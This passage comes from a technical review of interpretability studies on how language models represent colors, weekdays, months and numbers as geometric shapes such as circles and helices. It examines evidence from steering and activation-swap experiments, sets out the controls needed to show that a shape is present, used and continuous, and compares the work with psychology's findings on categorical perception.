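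Finally, the scores are on different scales. A rank correlation measures only whether the order is right, and with 14 items it can be high even if they lie on a line rather than a circle. CKA on thousands of descriptions is a stricter test. A correlation of 0.6 in one study and a CKA of 0.2 in the other would not show that one model represents color three times as well.

### Controls that would settle it

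The most direct test is to run the same colors through both procedures. A researcher could take one model, present each color as a hex code and as a description, pool the tokens in both ways, and compare the results with ratings and with CIELAB, using RSA and CKA for each comparison. Comparing the resulting 16 scores per layer would show which choices change the answer.

Each score needs a baseline from shuffled labels. Because researchers report the best of dozens of layers, they should also take the best layer after every shuffle. Otherwise they are comparing the highest of many real scores, which may be high partly by chance, with a typical score from shuffled labels.

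Singh and Chopra's circle needs a further control because the first two digits of a hex code give the amount of red, the next two green and the last two blue. One model's completion for #9B081A gave 60 percent red, 3 percent green and 10 percent blue, which is about right. A layer that represented only these three amounts could have a fair RSA score with people's ratings, because similar colors tend to have similar amounts of each. The circle would be better evidence of perceptual structure if distances in the layer matched people's ratings more closely than distances computed directly from the three amounts.

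The spelling of the codes could matter too, and well-chosen colors can separate its effect from that of the amounts of red, green and blue. #7F0000 and #800000 are almost identical reds but differ in two characters. #0F0000 and #FF0000 differ in only one character, but the first is nearly black and the second is bright red. If the activations follow the colors, the first pair should be much closer together than the second.

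Changing the prompt would test whether the model treats the codes as colors and the frequencies as sounds. The same characters could appear as the serial number of a machine part, and the same numbers as weights in grams. If the circle and the arc remain, they probably come from the characters and numbers themselves. If they disappear, the model organizes those characters and numbers differently when the text is about color or sound.

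Testing a different prompt could also help to explain why the circle fades. The last layers prepare the next token, and many continuations of "The description of the color given as #9B081A" don't depend on the exact hue. Prompting the model for the neighboring color on a color wheel would make the hue relevant to the next token. If the circle then lasted into the later layers, its disappearance in the original experiment would reflect the task rather than a general loss of color structure.

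## Does a model use the shape, and is anything represented between the points?

A plot of the weekdays in a model's activations contains seven points, and a researcher draws the circle through them. The plot can't show whether later layers respond to where the points lie, or whether any text would put an activation between Monday and Tuesday on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge the second problem in a footnote, where they call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope". Psychologists faced both questions about maps of people's judgments and tested each one separately.

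### Testing a map on people

If people use the distances on a map, the map should predict what they do in a task that wasn't used to make it. For example, the map made from people's similarity ratings of rocks predicted how people classified rocks.

An experimenter can study the gaps between items by making new items that fall in them and measuring how well people tell neighbors apart. In 1957 Alvin Liberman and his colleagues synthesized 14 syllables that changed in equal physical steps, so that the consonant went from "b" through "d" to "g". Listeners heard two syllables, A and B, then a repeat of one of them, and said which it was. They did much better when A and B lay on opposite sides of a boundary between two consonants than when both sounded like the same consonant, although the physical difference was just as large. Psychologists call this categorical perception.

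Liberman's team asked whether the names of the sounds could explain the result. Suppose a listener remembers only the name of each syllable, and guesses when A and B get the same name. If p and q are the probabilities of hearing A and B as "b" rather than "d", the chance of a correct answer is

½ + ½(p − q)²

If listeners could tell syllables apart only by the names they give them, they would score 50 percent, the same as guessing, on two syllables that everyone hears as "b". If they hear syllable A as "b" 90 percent of the time and syllable B as "b" only 10 percent of the time, the predicted score rises to 82 percent. Real listeners did somewhat better than predicted, so they retained something of the sound as well as its name. Later experimenters found that people do far better with vowels than predictions based on the names.

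These experiments test how people respond to real sounds that lie between other sounds, but it isn't clear that anything lies between the weekdays.

### Weekday and month circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles by grouping sparse-autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions. They scored 1,000 such groups from GPT-2 small by how hard it was to split each into simpler parts. A circle is hard to split because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position. The group for weekdays ranked 9th, the group for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the group for months 28th.

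To see whether models use the circles, they gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get 7 of the weekday questions and 12 of the month questions right. GPT-2 has a circle for weekdays and another for months but does no better than guessing, so a model can contain a circle without being able to use it for this task.

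For the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the day inside the model. They fitted a circle to the activations of the day names, using the five directions in which they varied most. While the model processed "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activation of "Monday" to the point for another day, such as Friday. They set everything else in that activation to its average over all the prompts, so that only the position on the circle still indicated the day there. In the early layers, moving it to Friday's point pushed the answer toward Sunday almost as strongly as inserting the whole activation from a Friday prompt. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

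The circle usually had a stronger effect than the five directions it came from. But when the researchers replaced those five directions, they left the rest of the activation in place, including anything that still indicated Monday. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the circle contains everything useful in the five directions.

They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. In Mistral, the highest-scoring answer depended mainly on the angle, which supports the idea that the model reads the day from the angle. But this is little evidence about whether anything is represented between the days' points. Because there are only seven possible answers, a chart of the highest-scoring ones splits into sectors whether the response within each sector is gradual or flat.

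Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the days of the week sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, so they tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral's layer 30, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

### The number helix

A model could work out two days after Monday by turning the circle two sevenths of the way around. Small networks trained only on clock arithmetic have learned to add in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such a method in three general language models as they added ordinary numbers. They described the activation of a number *a* as a weighted combination of

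a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term is a line and each value of T adds a circle, so the shape is a helix like the one Shepard proposed for pitch, but with four circles instead of two. The circle with a period of 10 gives the number's last digit, and the one with a period of 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers took a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix's point for the right one. They then measured how much the score of the right answer rose. For comparison, they inserted the whole original activation, its first nine principal components, or a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix. The table gives the largest rise at any layer:

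| Task | Whole activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than the nine components, even though PCA chooses components to capture the most variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. On the last three tasks, the helix did worse than the components, so the models probably use something there that the helix leaves out.

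The activation of the last token also fitted a helix for the sum, a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models compute this helix using the trigonometric identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not find where the models do this.

### Adding months as numbers

At least one model doesn't add months by rotating around the circle that represents them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found the expected circle of months at the token "August". The model combines the month with the number at the last token in layer 18, but they found no reliable circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 the model instead added 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as it does for ordinary sums. Later layers converted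 14 to February.

The best evidence comes from swapping activations between the two kinds of problem. When researchers moved the part of the activations that carries the answer from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they moved that part from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, the model produced 14, or sometimes 114. In swaps of this second kind, the model gave the expected sum, with or without an extra hundred, more than 60 percent of the time and never gave a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt, so the model had not yet reduced the sums to a month.

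The swaps also explain some of the model's mistakes. Even for questions it got wrong, it had the correct sum in 63 percent of the swaps. When asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, it correctly reached 30 but failed to convert that into a month.

These results are consistent with the experiments on the circle. Engels and colleagues changed the activation of the month's own token, which changed the month that later layers received. In Feucht and colleagues' account, those layers convert the month to a number before adding. The model can therefore use the circle to identify the month without using its shape to add, and twelve distinct points in some other arrangement might have worked as well. The study covers only one model and only counting forward. The model might use the circle differently to work out how many months separate July from September.

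### Steering along the curve

The experiments so far replaced one day or number with another. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations gradually instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer to get one point for each day, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven points.

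They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, which are lists of probabilities for the seven days and for everything else. The distance between two lists p and q is

d = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

This is 0 if the lists are identical, and 1 if no answer has any probability in both. The researchers then correlated distances along the output curve with two kinds of distance between activations:

| Concept | Along the activation curve | Straight through activation space |
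|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of this agreement follows from measuring along curves. If a model always gave a single day with complete certainty, every pair of its seven output lists would be 1 apart, so the lists would not form a circle. But a smooth curve through them in calendar order would still have seven equal stretches, and distances along it would perfectly match distances around any evenly spaced ring of activations. The real outputs do have some circular structure, because the model gives most of its leftover probability to neighboring days. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern in people, whose wrong answers about the current day were most often a neighboring day.

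When points are evenly spaced on a flat circle, the straight-line distances between them correlate at about 0.98 with the distances around it. The lower correlation of 0.53 for the months suggests that their curve bends through many more than two dimensions, as it would if it contained the faster waves that word statistics produce.

Correlations can't show that the curve affects the answers, so the researchers replaced the activation with each of 50 points on a path from one day to another. Along the curve, the probability moved through the days in order, such as from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped from the starting day to the final one, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. On average across the four concepts, outputs along the straight paths strayed about 2.8 times as far from the model's usual outputs,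 by one measure.

Geometry accounts for some of the jump. Suppose the model read the day only from the angle on a flat circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday would still cross the sectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, but only 29 percent of its length would lie in them, compared with two thirds of the path around the circle. The line would also cross them close to the center, where the signal for any day is weak.

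Straight steering also replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed at most 64 directions and kept the rest. This difference should hardly matter for the weekdays, since 49 prompts vary in at most 48 directions, but it could have made the straight path look worse for the 909 age prompts.

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve in the search. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the activation curve fairly closely, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is good evidence that positions near the curve at layer 28 matter to the output.

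### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, applied something close to a discrimination test to the same circle. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they moved the activation of the day's name around the curve at layer 2 and measured the change at the end of the sentence. Steps of equal size had little effect near each day and a large effect between days.

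They also measured sensitivity directly, as the size of the change at layer 28 for a tiny change at layer 2. On a map of the area around the curve, sensitivity was lowest along seven spokes that ran outward through the days. This is how much higher it was between the days than at them:

| Model | For changes along the curve | For changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 times | 1.12 times |
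| Mistral 7B | 6.68 times | 1.30 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 times | 1.01 times |

The pattern is strong in two of the models for movement around the circle, but much weaker when all directions count. It almost disappears in GPT-2 XL.

The day names could be causing the effect, as with Liberman's syllables, because the output includes a score for each name. When the researchers removed those names from the output, the effect shrank, but the seven peaks between days remained. Low sensitivity is still indirect evidence. Earlier studies found it around activations that ordinary text produces, but Gupta and colleagues say nobody yet knows what causes it or how reliably it identifies such activations.

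So they also looked for text that would fill the gaps. If the circle represented time continuously, the hours of Monday should spread up to about 26 degrees on either side of Monday's point, roughly halfway to Sunday and Tuesday. They tried 22 clock times with every weekday. Early times shifted the activation toward the previous day and late times toward the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

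The small shifts also had almost no effect on what the model predicted. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. Moving it the same distance along a direction that separated "late" from "early" changed the predicted time by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

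Uncertainty between two days could also produce activations in the gaps. The researchers tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," varying how strongly the wording favored one day. When the two days were two or three days apart, the activations formed a separate cluster for each day, along the line from the circle's center to that day. As the wording became more even, the clusters moved toward the center rather than toward each other. Averaging them would have produced a point in the gap where there were no activations. The result is least certain for neighboring days, the most important case, because their clusters were too close together to separate cleanly.

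Finally, they took 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The gaps between days at first appeared to be filled, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighboring days. They then ended each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven points together, and subtracting that shared shift cut the scatter to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters. The subtraction would not have hidden any rotation of the circle caused by the text.

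### Layer 2 and layer 28

The smooth transitions and the seven spokes come from different layers, tokens and prompts. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of the prompts by repeating their measurements on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. The output again changed in steps at the weekday's token in layer 2 and smoothly at the last token in layer 28, so the prompts can't explain the disagreement.

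The effects of layer and token are harder to separate, because no single token works at both layer 2 and layer 28. Steering the weekday's token gave the intended answer about 70 percent of the time up to layer 14, but by layer 22 it never did. Steering the last token failed until layer 18 and reached 83 percent at layer 31. The two tokens also represent different things, since the weekday's token holds the day named in the question and the last token holds the answer.

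One finding does suggest that the number of layers after the steered one matters. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 and measured the response at each later layer, the contrast between the days and the gaps grew with depth. The layers seem to sharpen the difference between one day and the next, and an activation changed at layer 28 passes through only a few more of them.

A smooth change in probability near the output also doesn't require the model to represent anything between the days. Suppose Monday's score starts 4 points above Tuesday's and ends 4 points below it, changing evenly along the path. If we ignore the other answers, the probability of Tuesday at five evenly spaced positions from start to end is 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. The halfway position is an even mixture of the two answers. It doesn't represent a time between Monday and Tuesday, and Gupta and colleagues'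 sentences about doubtful days suggest that the model doesn't normally represent doubt there either.

Both findings can be right. Following the curve is a good way to move the model's answer from one day to another late in its processing, even though the stretches between the days appear to represent nothing. Bhalla and colleagues also found that the output changed smoothly when they steered from Wednesday to Thursday, but this leaves open whether anything is represented between the two days.

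### Quantities with real values in between

Weekdays are an unusually hard case for a continuous curve, because language has no day between Monday and Tuesday. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that can take intermediate values. They gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with an average between 300 and 700. The model learned from each list to predict numbers with the same average and spread.

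As the average changed, the activations moved along a smooth curve. Probes that recognized particular averages also changed gradually along the curve, and the researchers could approximate the probe for 350 by interpolating between probes trained for other averages. Because a list can have an average of 350, ordinary inputs can test the gap between 300 and 400, whereas no text can test the gap between two days in this way. When the researchers steered the activations in a straight line from 300 to 700, the predictions were much too spread out by the time their average reached 500. Steering along the curve kept them closer to the right spread.

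Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with a physical position, using a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve between two positions moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line made it blur and then jump. The correlations they report for this network, 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines, are weaker evidence because they calculated the "output" from distances between activations, so the two quantities they compared were not independent.

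Images can also supply intermediate items. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes pictures that change gradually from yellow through orange to red, or from a standing man to a lying one. In a model that accepts images, the representations of the intermediate pictures fell along a line between those of the two ends. This supports continuity, but the plot shows only the plane that contains the two ends, so any bend out of that plane would not be visible.

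### Evidence for presence, use and continuity

To show that a shape is present, a researcher has to compare it with other shapes and with noise, and check that it belongs to the concept in question. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) made the last check in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, for addition and multiplication in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape that seems to represent the last digit may really represent 21. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions for such related quantities and fitted the shapes again. In 81 percent of 1,330 cases, the shape's advantage over a generic curve did not grow, and they classed the shape as inherited from a related quantity.

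Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test. The tests checked whether a probe could read the quantity, whether its shape was clear, whether the shape was its own rather than inherited from related quantities, and whether removing the shape's directions changed the output. The number is low partly because the thresholds are strict and partly because the inheritance test can reject a quantity that the model does represent but builds from related ones. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others did (42 percent compared with 41), so a shape can fail the inheritance test and still affect the model's answer.

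To show that a model uses the shape, a researcher has to change the activation's position on the shape and nothing else. If this has more effect than an equally large change in a random direction, the output depends on the position. To show that the model computes with the geometry, for example by rotating a circle, the researcher also has to find where the computation happens and check that the shape is present there. When Feucht and colleagues ran this test for the months, they did not find the shape there.

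Showing that a representation is continuous requires inputs that naturally produce activations between the sampled points, in the right order and in roughly the right places. Moving an activation to one of those places should also have the effect that the intermediate value would have, and this should be tested in an early layer as well as a late one. Uneven sensitivity alone doesn't rule out continuity, because a model could represent every shade from green to blue and still react most strongly to changes at the boundary between the two names.

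Color would suit such a test, and Gupta and colleagues suggest it as a next step. A researcher could use hex codes that run from green to blue in small steps, record where the activations fall, and steer between them at several layers. The names the model gives the colors would show where its category boundaries lie. If its sensitivity peaked at those boundaries and the names accounted for the peaks, the result would be categorical perception on a continuous curve. If the activations for intermediate codes instead clustered around a few points, the curve would have gaps like those between the weekdays.
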